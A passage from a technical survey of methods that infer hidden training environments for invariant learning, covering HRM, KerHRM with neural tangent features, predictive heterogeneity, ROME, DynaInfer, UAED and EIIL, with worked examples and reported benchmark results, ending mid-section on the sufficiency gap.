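Part of this gap has since narrowed, because others have studied EM for mixtures of linear regressions in its own right. *Structural Properties, Cycloid Trajectories and Non-Asymptotic Guarantees of EM Algorithm* (2025) proves fast convergence for two regressions when the labels have no noise. The guarantee holds for any mixing weights, however unequal, and for any starting point, provided a few iterations of a simpler version of EM are run first. The number of examples needs to grow only in proportion to the number of features. *Characterizing Evolution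 in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression* (2025) studies models with more regressions than the data contain. The error after $t$ steps falls only as $1/\sqrt{t}$ if the initial weights are equal, but by at least a constant factor at each step if they are unequal.

Neither result covers HRM fully. Its labels are noisy, and the rejected features may explain only part of them. Most importantly, convergence of the clustering within one round doesn't show what happens from one round to the next. In notes published with the code, Liu reports that another round sometimes fails to improve the results or makes them worse. The code runs a fixed number of rounds and keeps the last, so it has no safeguard against this.

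According to the notes, users must also tune the settings carefully for each task. The weight on the gradient-variance penalty ranges from 0.1 to 1,000. Another setting is the true number of invariant features, which is unknown, so Liu suggests entering the total number of features and adjusting the strength of the gate penalty instead. If the gates end up clearly separated, the user discards features whose gates are below a threshold (0.20 in the simulation), but if they are close together, Liu keeps them as continuous weights. Even with the supplied settings, a user may not reproduce the published numbers exactly. All the experiments used linear models.

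HRM's most restrictive assumption is that each raw variable is either invariant or variant. This is reasonable for tables in healthcare, finance or marketing, where each column usually has its own meaning. It fails for photographs such as those in Waterbirds, where the same pixel can show a feather in one image and a lake in the next, so no fixed mask over pixels separates the bird from its background. A network could learn better features, but learning invariant ones discards the variant information that HRM clusters on. Liu and colleagues left this problem to later work and took it up the same year in KerHRM, a kernel version of the algorithm.

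## Extending the algorithm to learned features

Colored MNIST shows why HRM's mask fails on images. Suppose each image has a red channel and a green channel. Where a red digit has ink, the red value is 1 and the green value is 0, and for a green digit the values are reversed. The sum of the two values gives the digit's shape, and their difference gives its colour. If HRM closes the gates on the red channel, red digits become blank images and green ones stay visible, so the remaining columns still reveal the colour.

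A neural network could learn to add the two channels, but its representations of a red 7 and a green 7 would then be identical, so HRM could not use them to cluster by colour. Unlike a mask, whose complement always contains the rejected columns, a learned representation has no obvious complement.

Liu and colleagues designed KerHRM to solve both problems. The conference version of their paper is titled *Integrated Latent Heterogeneity and Invariance Learning in Kernel Space* (2021). KerHRM replaces the network with an approximation that is linear in the network's parameters. In a linear model, the invariant predictor corresponds to a direction, and whatever is perpendicular to it can replace HRM's rejected columns.

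### Neural tangent features

Let $f_w(x)$ be a network with parameters $w$, and let $w_0$ be their initial values. If training changes the parameters only slightly, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the new network well:

$$f_w(x)\approx f_{w_0}(x)+g(x)^\top(w-w_0),\qquad g(x)=\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x).$$

The vector $g(x)$ has one entry per parameter, which measures how much the output for $x$ would change if that parameter changed slightly. These entries are the *neural tangent features* of $x$. The *neural tangent kernel* of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is the inner product $g(x)^\top g(x')$, which is large when the same parameter change would raise the output for both.

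For example, a toy network $f_w(x)=w_1w_2x$ might start at $w_0=(1,2)$. For $x=3$, the output is 6 and the tangent features are $(6,3)$. If both parameters rise by 0.1, the linear approximation gives 6.9 and the true output is 6.93. If both rise by 1, the approximation gives 15 and the true output is 18.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a model is linear in its parameters but can be highly non-linear in its inputs. It is ordinary linear regression on a fixed set of complicated features, so KerHRM can use the tools of linear regression on features that raw pixels do not provide.

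### Reducing the number of features

There are usually far too many tangent features to use directly. A network with 392 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,024 units has about 403,000 parameters, so 5,000 images would produce a table of 2 billion numbers. KerHRM shortens the table with a *singular value decomposition*. If $G$ has one row of tangent features per training example, then

$$G\approx VSU^\top,\qquad z(x)=U^\top g(x),\qquad \theta=U^\top(w-w_0).$$

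The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the $k$ largest singular values, and the columns of $U$ are the $k$ directions in which the tangent features are largest overall. Each example now has $k$ features $z(x)$, and the network becomes

$$f_w(x)\approx f_{w_0}(x)+\theta^\top z(x).$$

Some evidence suggests that this loses little. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that a few directions contain most of the variation in the tangent kernels of trained image classifiers. But the decomposition ranks directions by size and ignores the labels. In Waterbirds, a direction that matters only for the few waterbirds on land could therefore be small enough to drop. The approximation would still look good overall, even though it had lost the examples that reveal the spurious feature.

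### One round of KerHRM

After this preparation, KerHRM repeats four steps.

1. Cluster the examples by how their labels depend on the current clustering features, using the same mixture of regressions as HRM. In the first round, these are all of $z(x)$.
2. Learn an invariant direction $\theta_{\text{inv}}$ from the resulting environments.
3. Steer the original network towards that direction.
4. Remove the direction from $z(x)$ to get new clustering features.

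For the second step, KerHRM sets $\theta_{\text{inv}}$ to the $\theta$ that minimises the loss plus a gradient-variance penalty like HRM's. It has no raw columns to select, so it drops the gates and relies on the direction of $\theta$.

The third step transfers the result to the network. Its parameters should change so that $U^\top(w-w_0)$ points along $\theta_{\text{inv}}$. Many changes satisfy this, because the network has far more parameters than there are reduced features ($k$). The shortest is $w-w_0=U\theta_{\text{inv}}$, but the linear approximation may be poor if this step is long. KerHRM instead trains the original network and guides its parameter change towards the invariant direction. The final predictor is the network itself, so it can make predictions on new images without computing their tangent features.

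In the fourth step, KerHRM subtracts from each example its component along the invariant direction:

$$z_{\text{var}}(x)=z(x)-\frac{\theta_{\text{inv}}^\top z(x)}{\|\theta_{\text{inv}}\|^2}\,\theta_{\text{inv}}.$$

After this subtraction, the linear invariant predictor gives the same output for every example, since $\theta_{\text{inv}}^\top z_{\text{var}}(x)=0$. The next round of clustering can use only the remaining information.

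### A two-Gaussian example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the projection with two Gaussian distributions. We can work through a version with simple numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and there are two hidden features:

$$s=y+\text{noise},\qquad v=m_e\,y+\text{noise}.$$

The two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The coefficient $m_e$ is 2 in one environment and −2 in the other, so $s$ is invariant and $v$ is variant. The learner receives only the columns $A=s+v$ and $B=s-v$.

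No mask works here, because both columns reverse their relation to the label between environments. The average of $A$ is $3y$ in the first environment and $-y$ in the second, while the average of $B$ is $-y$ in the first and $3y$ in the second. HRM would therefore have to reject both columns, even though their sum, $A+B=2s$, has the same relation to the label in both environments.

Now suppose the learner has the two environments. For squared error, the gradients in the two environments agree only if both columns have a weight of 0.5. The best invariant predictor gives each a weight of 0.25, so the penalty on its own produces weights twice as large as they should be. But the weights have the right direction, $(1,1)$, and the projection depends only on the direction.

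For example, if $s=2$ and $v=1$, the learner receives $(3,1)$. Subtracting its component along $(1,1)$, which is $(2,2)$, leaves $(1,-1)$. In general, the projection turns $(s+v,\,s-v)$ into $(v,-v)$, so only the variant feature remains. Regressing the label on $v$ gives a slope of 0.4 in one environment and −0.4 in the other, the kind of difference the clustering step is designed to detect.

The separation is this clean only because the example is symmetrical. Suppose instead that two invariant features each equal $y$ plus noise, with noise variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The best predictor weights them in the ratio 4 to 1. Projecting out the direction $(4,1)$ leaves, up to scale, the first feature minus four times the second. For a given $y$ this averages $-3y$, so some invariant information survives the projection and can influence the next division.

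A wrong first direction is more serious. If the first clustering leads the learner to choose $v$, the projection leaves $s$ for the next round of clustering, which makes $s$ look unreliable. As in HRM, the loop can reinforce the error.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared KerHRM with their own method. They ran KerHRM ten times because its results varied so much between random starts. The table gives the accuracies they reported on Colored MNIST with 20% label noise, when the colour disagrees with the label in 10%, 50% or 90% of test images. They gave IRM ideal environments, one with the images whose colour matched the label and one with the rest.

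| Method | 10% disagree | 50% disagree | 90% disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.4% | 55.0% | 21.7% |
| EIIL | 79.6% | 71.7% | 63.1% |
| KerHRM, all ten runs | 74.3% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| KerHRM, best five runs | 71.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% |
| IRM, ideal environments | 77.8% | 76.8% | 75.2% |

A predictor that ignored colour would have the same accuracy in all three columns. From the first and last columns, we can calculate that KerHRM was right on about 76% of images whose colour agreed with the label and 56% of those whose colour didn't. For ERM, the figures are 97% and 13%. KerHRM therefore relied on colour much less than ERM did, but still used it. Its 74.3% accuracy in the first column is also below the 80% that shape allows, so part of the shortfall came from recognising digits poorly. This may be because Huang and colleagues trained it on only 5,000 images, as it is computationally demanding,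 while the other methods had 50,000.

Even a perfect invariant predictor would score below ERM in the first column, where the colours are much like those in training. Predicting from colour alone is correct on 90% of these images, and predicting from shape alone on at most 80%. For the same reason, a predictor that ignores colour should have lower training accuracy than ERM, unless it memorises individual images. High training accuracy is therefore a warning sign on this dataset. Low training accuracy doesn't prove invariance, because a model that has learned very little also has it. Changing the colours, as this test does, distinguishes such a model from an invariant predictor.

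The spread between KerHRM's runs is more worrying. With 90% of colours in disagreement, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, compared with less than 1 point for every other method. The best five runs averaged 66.1% and all ten averaged 58.0%, so the other five averaged only 49.9%, the same as guessing. A user without test data from a new environment might not know whether their run was one of the good ones.

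Results on Adult-Confounded were similar. This version of the Adult income data has a training set in which 90% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, and a test set with these percentages reversed. ERM scored 92.4% on data like the training set and 40.7% on the reversed data. KerHRM scored 82.4% and 67.9%, and EIIL scored 70.2% on the reversed data. KerHRM's scores on the reversed data had a standard deviation of 9.3 points, with its best five runs averaging 75.6% and the other five about 60%. In some runs, its performance hardly improved from one round to the next. Huang and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues had also observed this.

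Huang and colleagues also used a regression task from the KerHRM paper. The task resembles HRM's selection-bias simulation, with 1,000 majority and 100 minority examples, but a random rotation scrambles the features. When they reversed the strong correlation in the test data, the mean squared error was 5.43 for ERM, 3.68 for EIIL and 3.61 for KerHRM (standard deviation 1.08). On data like the training set, the error was 0.77 for ERM and 1.25 for KerHRM.

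The tests suggest that KerHRM usually reduces reliance on spurious features, but its advantage over EIIL depends on which runs one counts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that KerHRM, like HRM, has no guarantee of convergence, and the variation between runs shows that this is a problem in practice.

### How far the approximation holds

KerHRM relies on the linear approximation in two ways. The tangent features must contain a direction that separates invariant from variant information, and moving the network along that direction must have roughly the effect the linear model predicts.

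The approximation is exact in certain limits. Simon and colleagues explain that if the hidden layers become infinitely wide and the initial weights shrink at the usual rate, each weight barely moves during training, but the many tiny changes together alter the output substantially. Researchers call this regime *lazy*. The scale of the output also matters. In one experiment with a network of 200 hidden units, multiplying the output by 30 produced lazy training, while multiplying it by 0.1 made the weights grow and line up with the features of the target function.

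A lazy network has a serious weakness for KerHRM's purpose because its internal features hardly change. If the initial network has no useful feature for a bird's plumage, lazy training won't create one. Simon and colleagues list the lack of feature learning as the main way linearised networks are unrealistic, and add that estimates based on them often overstate how much data a real network needs.

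Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured this difference in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. In realistic settings, adding data reduced the error of real networks faster than that of their tangent kernels. Computing the kernel after pre-training on a fixed number of examples did not close the gap. The kernel also kept changing through most of training, so tangent features computed at the start may describe the finished network poorly.

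Fine-tuning a pre-trained model is a more promising case, since the model starts with useful features and may need only small changes. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether the linear approximation held and the tangent features stayed nearly fixed on 14 language tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per label. Both conditions held consistently in eight of the tasks, according to thresholds the researchers chose by hand. One threshold was lenient, requiring the linearised model to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

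A suitable prompt was essential, and the approximation worked best when the prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, which the model had already learned to do. The approximation consistently failed on MultiNLI, one of the standard datasets for spurious correlations. With 16 examples per label, fine-tuning scored 59.2% and the tangent kernel scored 53.0%. The gap was larger with 64 examples per label, where they scored 68.7% and 60.4%.

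Training can also keep a model close to its linear approximation. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, penalised the squared distance between the fine-tuned and pre-trained parameters. They proved that a strong enough penalty limits the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linearised version, though the bound grows with training time. On SST-2, a sentiment task, a penalty of 10 reduced the measured difference from 2.79 to 2.30 and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 91.6% to 91.2%. A penalty of 50 reduced the difference to 1.71 and accuracy to 89.3%. However, a very weak penalty of 0.1 increased the difference to 3.40.

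These results make KerHRM more plausible for light fine-tuning than for training a network from scratch. The researchers measured ordinary accuracy and closeness to the linear model, so the results do not show that tangent features separate invariant from variant information.

The other barrier is the computation and memory required. Mahowald and colleagues estimate that directly calculating the tangent kernel for ResNet50, a standard image network, on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet would take at least $4.2\times10^{19}$ operations and require storing $1.69\times10^{12}$ numbers. By compressing the data and the gradients, they reduced the resources needed for kernel calculations by up to five orders of magnitude on a medium-sized image task. They did not test how well the compressed data preserve small subpopulations, and whether the method would help KerHRM depends on this.

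Liu and colleagues name complex data as a limit of their method. Huang and colleagues left KerHRM out of their experiments on larger pre-trained networks because of how much computation it needs, so their comparison has no KerHRM results for Waterbirds or for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

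## Later methods that divide data by how well models fit it

HRM and KerHRM put examples in the same environment when one regression fits them all. Several later methods keep this principle but change how they measure fit, which information they use to assign examples, or what they do with the groups.

### Predictive heterogeneity

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Heterogeneity*, turned the principle into a measure of a whole dataset. It states how much more useful the inputs become if we divide the data and give each part its own model. The measure builds on *usable information*, a concept from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Ordinary mutual information assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, while usable information allows only models from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$, such as linear models:

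$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that a model in the family can reach with the input, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the lowest it can reach without it. For divided data, each environment has its own best models, and $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y\mid\mathcal{E})$ is the average usable information, weighted by the size of each environment. *Predictive heterogeneity* is the largest gain that any division can bring:

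$$\sup_{\mathcal{E}}\ I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y\mid\mathcal{E})-I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y).$$

Comparing the model with one that receives no input rules out the useless division by label alone, because the input adds nothing when every label in a part is the same. HRM's likelihood does not rule out this division.

To find the best division into $K$ parts, the algorithm gives each example $i$ a probability $w_{ij}$ of belonging to part $j$ and solves

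$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=1}^K w_{ij}\,\ell\bigl(f_{\theta_j^*(W)}(x_i),y_i\bigr)+U(W,Y),$$

where $\theta_j^*(W)$ are the parameters that best fit part $j$ under the current probabilities. In regression, $U$ is the variance of the average label between parts. In classification, it is minus the average entropy of the labels within parts, so it favours parts with mixed labels. The algorithm trains the $K$ models, then moves the probabilities along the gradient of the objective, taking into account how they affected the models' latest training step. HRM's expectation–maximisation step cannot efficiently solve this problem, because it maximises a likelihood without $U$.

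The measure is less sensitive to small subpopulations. Liu, Wu and colleagues analyse a linear model in which a spurious feature depends on part of the label through a coefficient $r_e$ that differs between subpopulations. If the feature has little noise, the heterogeneity is roughly proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(r_e)/\mathbb{E}[r_e^2]$. When $r_e=1$ in the majority and $-1$ in a minority of share $p$, this ratio is $4p(1-p)$. It equals 1 for two equal groups, 0.64 for a 20% minority and 0.19 for a 5% minority. Mismatched birds make up 5% of Waterbirds.

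### An application to COVID-19 deaths

The main application uses symptoms, existing diseases and demographic details to predict death among COVID-positive patients in Brazil, based on 6,882 patients' records from February to May 2020. With linear models, the algorithm found three groups. Among the patients who died, those in the first group were mostly over 70 and had high rates of kidney, liver and neurological disease. Those in the second were around 60 and had far fewer underlying diseases. Those in the third varied widely in age across the middle years and had few underlying diseases, but much more vomiting and diarrhoea.

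A logistic regression on all the patients gave the largest coefficients to blood oxygen and five chronic conditions. In the middle-aged group, the six largest coefficients were for fever, cough, kidney disease, vomiting, shortness of breath and diarrhoea. Other studies had also linked digestive symptoms to severe COVID-19. Liu, Wu and colleagues point out that doctors using the model fitted to all patients might underestimate the danger to younger patients with severe symptoms.

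The groups are harder to use for prediction because each patient's group depends on the outcome as well as the symptoms, so a doctor cannot place a new patient in a group without knowing whether that patient will die. Sorting patients partly by outcome can also create associations within groups that do not exist in the population.

If the groups are real, an invariant predictor may not be the right response. Liu and Cui (2025) argue in *Data Heterogeneity Modeling for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that when prediction mechanisms differ, users should not assume invariance and need more input features or several models.

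### Mixture models for fairness

ROME ("robust mixture ensemble") uses several models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* for cases where developers have sensitive attributes $S$, such as race and sex, but may not be allowed to put them into the models that predict the outcome. ROME instead uses $S$ to help decide which model to use.

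In the neural version, a *gating network* gives example $i$ a weight $w_{ij}$ for each of $G$ groups, and the weights add up to 1. Each group has an *expert*, a network $f_j$ that receives only the non-sensitive features $a_i$. The prediction is $\hat y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}f_j(a_i)$, and training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}+\alpha\max_j\mathcal{L}_j,\qquad \mathcal{L}_j=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_j|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}_j}w_{ij}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2,$$

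where $\mathcal{I}_j$ contains the examples with $w_{ij}>0.1$. Unlike the groups in predictive heterogeneity, these memberships depend only on inputs, so ROME can assign a new person.

The group loss can fall without any prediction improving, because it divides by the number of examples and not by their total weight. Suppose every squared error is 1 and there are two groups. If the gate assigns each example entirely to one group, both group losses are 1. If it gives every example a weight of 0.5 in each group, both losses fall to 0.5. The main experiments use $\alpha=0.05$, which limits this effect but also means that training mostly minimises average error.

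The table gives the squared error in the worst audited group for three tasks: predicting law students' first-year grades, violent crime in communities and personal income. "Best restricted baseline" is the best result from an existing method whose predictor did not receive the sensitive attributes.

| Method | Grades | Crime | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best restricted baseline | 0.8269 | 0.0298 | 0.0053 |
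| Ordinary network with sensitive attributes | 0.8184 | 0.0285 | 0.0046 |
| ROME, gate uses sensitive attributes | 0.8144 | 0.0287 | 0.0047 |
| ROME, gate uses all features | 0.8127 | 0.0271 | 0.0049 |

ROME beats the restricted baselines on all three tasks. But the ordinary network with sensitive attributes also beats those baselines, so much of ROME's advantage probably comes from using the attributes in its gate. Whether a law or policy allows this indirect use is a separate question.

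No one knows the true latent groups in these datasets, so Liu, Liu and colleagues measured errors in groups defined by recorded attributes, such as combinations of sex and age for the law students, rather than in the groups that ROME learned. A low error in the worst audited group therefore doesn't show that the error is low in every latent group. The choice of audited groups also affects how ROME compares with other methods. When the researchers divided the communities by the shares of Black and Hispanic residents, the version of ROME that gates on sensitive attributes had a worst-group error of 0.0407, higher than the 0.0379 of a fair-regression baseline.

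ROME also has a linear version, which fits a mixture of regressions by expectation–maximisation and then combines them into one robust predictor. In a simulation with four latent groups, it reduced worst-group error from 36.56 to 32.59. The label noise had a variance of only 0.01, so nearly all the remaining error came from using one predictor for groups with very different coefficients. On the real datasets, this version sometimes failed to converge or learned nearly the same regression for every group.

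### Environments in dynamical systems

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, apply the same principle to systems that change over time, such as populations of predators and prey. Each training example is a trajectory $x^i_t$, and all its points follow the differential equation of one unknown environment. Their method, DynaInfer, learns parameters $\theta$ shared by all environments, parameters $\phi_e$ specific to each, and an environment $\hat e_i$ for each trajectory:

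$$\min_{\hat e,\theta,\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^N\int\Bigl\|\frac{dx^i_t}{dt}-h(x^i_t;\theta,\phi_{\hat e_i})\Bigr\|^2dt+\lambda\sum_{e=1}^M\Omega(\phi_e).$$

The penalty $\Omega$ discourages using environment-specific parameters to fit patterns that the shared parameters could fit. DynaInfer assigns each trajectory to the environment whose network predicts it with the lowest loss, retrains the networks on the new assignment, and repeats. This resembles k-means clustering, with networks in place of cluster centres. Neither step can raise the objective if training finds the best parameters each time, but the procedure can still stop at a poor local solution.

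The researchers tested three simulated systems: predators and prey in nine environments, a chemical reaction in three and a fluid in four. They combined DynaInfer with existing methods that normally need environment labels. With LEADS, one of these methods, the predator–prey test error was 0.074 when all trajectories were assigned to one environment, 0.00049 when each had its own, 0.000079 with DynaInfer and 0.000070 with the true labels. On the chemical system, the error was lower with DynaInfer than with the true labels, at 0.000041 against 0.00013. With another method, CoDA, however, the predator–prey error was nearly six times as high with DynaInfer as with the true labels.

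Trajectories make the assignment much easier than it is for HRM. In the earlier example with two regression lines, a single observation on the minority line had a 28% chance of joining the minority environment when $\sigma=1$. If we know that two such observations have the same source and independent noise, the chance rises to 74%, and with three it rises to 95%. Most pooled datasets don't record which observations belong together.

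DynaInfer also has an easier goal than HRM, because it keeps a separate component for each environment. In tests on the training environments, it uses the first part of a new trajectory to choose the component. For new environments, the researchers fine-tuned the model with environment labels.

### Learning transformations instead of groups

Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, do not assign training examples to environments at all. Their method, UAED, creates environments by transforming the data, for example by rotating or recolouring images. It learns a distribution $\Pi_\phi$ over the transformations $\gamma$ together with the predictor:

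$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\gamma\sim\Pi_\phi}[R^{e(\gamma)}(\theta)]+\eta\,\mathcal{P}(\theta;\Pi_\phi)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\Pi_\phi\,\|\,\Pi_0).$$

The penalty $\mathcal{P}$ can come from IRM, REx or a similar method, and the last term keeps the distribution close to a fixed starting distribution $\Pi_0$.

On Colored MNIST, the IRM version reached 72.3% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 66.8% for ordinary IRM. But the transformations change how strongly colour agrees with the label, so the user has already specified which feature is spurious. Someone who knows this could remove the colour instead, which worked about as well in *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

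Matymov and colleagues' objective, as written, favours easy environments, although they describe the learned environments as challenging ones that expose the predictor's weaknesses. It favours easy ones because it minimises the loss over the distribution of environments as well as over the predictor. One of their experiments fits this reading. The distribution settled where colour disagrees with the label about 35% of the time. Without the objective's last term, the distribution moved to about 20%, where colour is a better guide and the task is easier, and accuracy fell to 67.5%.

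The Waterbirds results give little evidence that learning the distribution helps. On a small network, the Group DRO version reached 78.0% worst-group accuracy with or without the learned distribution. A larger network reached 87.8%, compared with 86.0% for Group DRO, but the Group DRO figure comes from Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels, determined when training stopped.

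### Easy to fit or hard for a shared predictor

Predictive heterogeneity and DynaInfer search for parts of the data that are easy to fit separately. EIIL, by Creager and colleagues, instead fixes one predictor and searches for the division of the data on which that predictor most violates invariance. These two objectives can produce different environments.

For example, a dataset might contain 100 coloured digits, 50 with each label. Colour does not match the label in 10 images. Shape does not match it in 20, ten with each label, and is equally reliable whether or not colour matches. The shared predictor uses only colour. We can divide the images by whether colour matches the label or by whether shape does. Either way, one simple rule predicts every label in one part, and the reverse rule predicts every label in the other.

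| Labels of the 10 colour mismatches | Division | Usable information | Colour rule's error in the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of each | By colour match | 1 bit | 0% and 100% |
| Five of each | By shape match | 1 bit | 10% and 10% |
| All the same | By colour match | 0.89 bits | 0% and 100% |
| All the same | By shape match | 1 bit | 10% and 10% |

If the mismatches have balanced labels, predictive heterogeneity does not favour one division over the other. If they all have the same label, it favours dividing by shape, because the input cannot improve prediction in a part with only one label. A learner seeking invariance would then reject shape and keep colour. Dividing so that the colour rule fails gives the useful division in both cases, but only because the shared predictor relied on colour. If the predictor had relied on shape, dividing so that its rule fails would also have split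 the images by shape.

The aims can also differ when the shared predictor is more flexible than the models fitted to each part of the data. For example, separate linear models for young and old patients may fit much better than one linear model for all patients, while a shared neural network may already have learned the rule for each group and work well on both.

In the experiments of Liu, Wu and colleagues, dividing data into groups that are easy to fit worked better than EIIL's division. They simulated 10,000 examples, 80% with a positive spurious correlation and 20% with a negative one. On test data with a stronger negative correlation, the squared error was 0.74 for ERM, 1.43 for EIIL and 0.42 for a model that weighted their inferred groups equally. On a version of Colored MNIST with 20% label noise and fully reversed test colours, accuracy was 40.6% for ERM, 61.0% for EIIL and 69.2%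 for equal weighting. Using IRM on the same groups raised accuracy to 72.7%, so most of the improvement over ERM came from the division. With groups from k-means clustering of the inputs, equal weighting reached 32.8%.

### Choosing the number of environments

All these methods except UAED need the number of groups, $K$, to be chosen in advance, and the training objective is a poor guide to that choice. The exact value of predictive heterogeneity never falls as $K$ increases, because splitting a group at random loses nothing. For the COVID data, Liu, Wu and colleagues tried two to six groups and chose three. With more than three, the extra groups disappeared during optimisation.

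They suggest increasing $K$ until the measured heterogeneity starts to grow more slowly. They also suggest comparing the fitted models, because two nearly identical models are a sign that the algorithm has split one subpopulation in two. In a simulation with four true subpopulations, using fewer than four groups raised test errors, though they stayed below ERM's, and using more than four made little difference. Liu, He and colleagues found a similar pattern with DynaInfer, which usually did best with the true number of environments and stayed stable above it, so they suggest adding environments until performance peaks.

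These results suggest that it is better to start with too many groups than too few. However, both come from simulations with distinct environments, and performance can peak at the right number of groups only if the validation data contain the relevant differences.

ROME's linear version can choose the number of experts using AIC or BIC, which reward fit but penalise extra parameters. For the neural version, Liu, Liu and colleagues compared two, three and four experts on held-out data. On the income task, one version of the gate did best with two experts and the other with four, so the number that predicts best can't be taken as a count of the subpopulations that exist.

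Another approach is to set a minimum environment size. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) clusters examples by their domain features and merges any environment below the minimum into its nearest neighbour. This makes estimates within each environment more stable, but with a minimum of 100, the 56 waterbirds on land could never form their own environment.

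### Telling subpopulations from noise

Noise can look like a subpopulation. In an example with four equally common data points, $y$ is $2x$ plus noise of $+1$ or $-1$, so $y$ is 3 or 1 when $x=1$, and $-1$ or $-3$ when $x=-1$. The line $y=2x$ leaves a squared error of 1. If we divide the points by the sign of the noise, the parallel lines $y=2x+1$ and $y=2x-1$ fit the two parts perfectly. Predictive heterogeneity correctly measures no gain from this split, because the variance of the label within each part also falls by 1. It therefore avoids the problem that HRM's clustering has with parallel lines.

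But we can also pair the points so that $y=3x$ fits one part and $y=x$ fits the other. The average variance of the label then stays at 5 while the error falls from 1 to 0, so the measure counts all the noise as heterogeneity. Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that the heterogeneity is zero for a linear relation with independent noise, but only if the noise stays independent of the input within each part. Their algorithm does not enforce this condition. In their simulation of such a relation, however, the estimate approached zero as the sample grew, so the algorithm may not find such divisions in practice. They also state an error bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but that rate requires a limit on how freely membership can vary between examples, which their definition does not include.

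Two real populations, one following $y=3x$ and the other $y=x$, would produce the same four points. More varied inputs can help distinguish them from the single noisy line. At $x=2$, the line gives 5 or 3, while the two populations give 6 or 2. This doesn't work if the noise might grow with the input.

Methods for finding bad labels help only partly. Liu and Cui describe some that track a model's confidence in each example during training and flag those that stay hard to learn. These examples are often mislabelled, but they can also come from a rare subpopulation. One practical check is to simulate labels from the single pooled model with realistic noise, divide the simulated data in the same way, and see whether dividing the real data gives a clearly larger gain.

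The most convincing check compares the groups with an attribute that the algorithm never received. Liu, Wu and colleagues predicted crop yields from weather and location, without data on whether each place grew wheat or rice. The two groups they found closely matched a map of the two crops, apart from some areas such as the Tibetan Plateau. Most hidden groups have no such map to check against, and many may have no sharp boundaries. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) therefore treats subgroups as one useful way to represent variation. Their usefulness does not prove that a population consists of separate natural types.

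## Inferring environments from a biased reference model

*Environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL) starts with a model that has already learned a shortcut. If a model relies on a spurious feature, its mistakes show which examples that feature is misleading on. Unlike HRM, EIIL goes through its steps only once. The method first appeared in *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020), and the 2021 paper extended the tests to larger datasets.

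1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that the frozen model violates invariance as much as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on these environments, using IRM or Group DRO.

### The objective

In the second step, each example $i$ has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, defines the soft risk of an environment and maximises its gradient:

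$$\max_q\ \sum_{e}\Bigl|\nabla_{w|w=1}\tilde R^e(w)\Bigr|,\qquad \tilde R^e(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N q_i(e)\,\ell\bigl(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\bigr).$$

This is the penalty that IRMv1 trains a model to reduce, with the environments fixed. EIIL instead fixes the model and changes the environments to increase the penalty. It starts each example's environment probabilities at random values and updates them by gradient ascent, for 10,000 steps on Colored MNIST and 20,000 on Waterbirds. It then draws each example's environment from its final probabilities.

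The search is fast because it computes the frozen model's outputs only once. On Waterbirds, the search and the reference model together increased the training time from 4.716 to 4.737 hours. Creager also tried alternately updating the model and the environments, but found no benefit.

For two classes, we can work out which division wins. Let $m_i$ be the reference model's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one, so $m_i$ is positive when the model is right. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient from example $i$ is

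$$g_i=-\frac{m_i}{1+e^{m_i}},$$

which is negative for every correct answer and positive for every mistake. When gradients with opposite signs share an environment, they partly cancel. The objective can never exceed $\frac1N\sum_i|g_i|$, and if the model makes some mistakes, it reaches that value only when all the mistakes are in one environment and all the correct answers are in the other. The elaborate search therefore has a simple solution, which is to separate the examples that the reference model gets wrong from those it gets right. The 2020 version divides each sum by the environment's total weight instead of $N$, so there the best division can also depend on how confident the model is.

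### Proposition 1 and Colored MNIST

Creager and colleagues justify the division with a different measure, the *sufficiency gap*. For a model with output $S(x)$, it is the average difference between what the same output implies about the label in the two environments:

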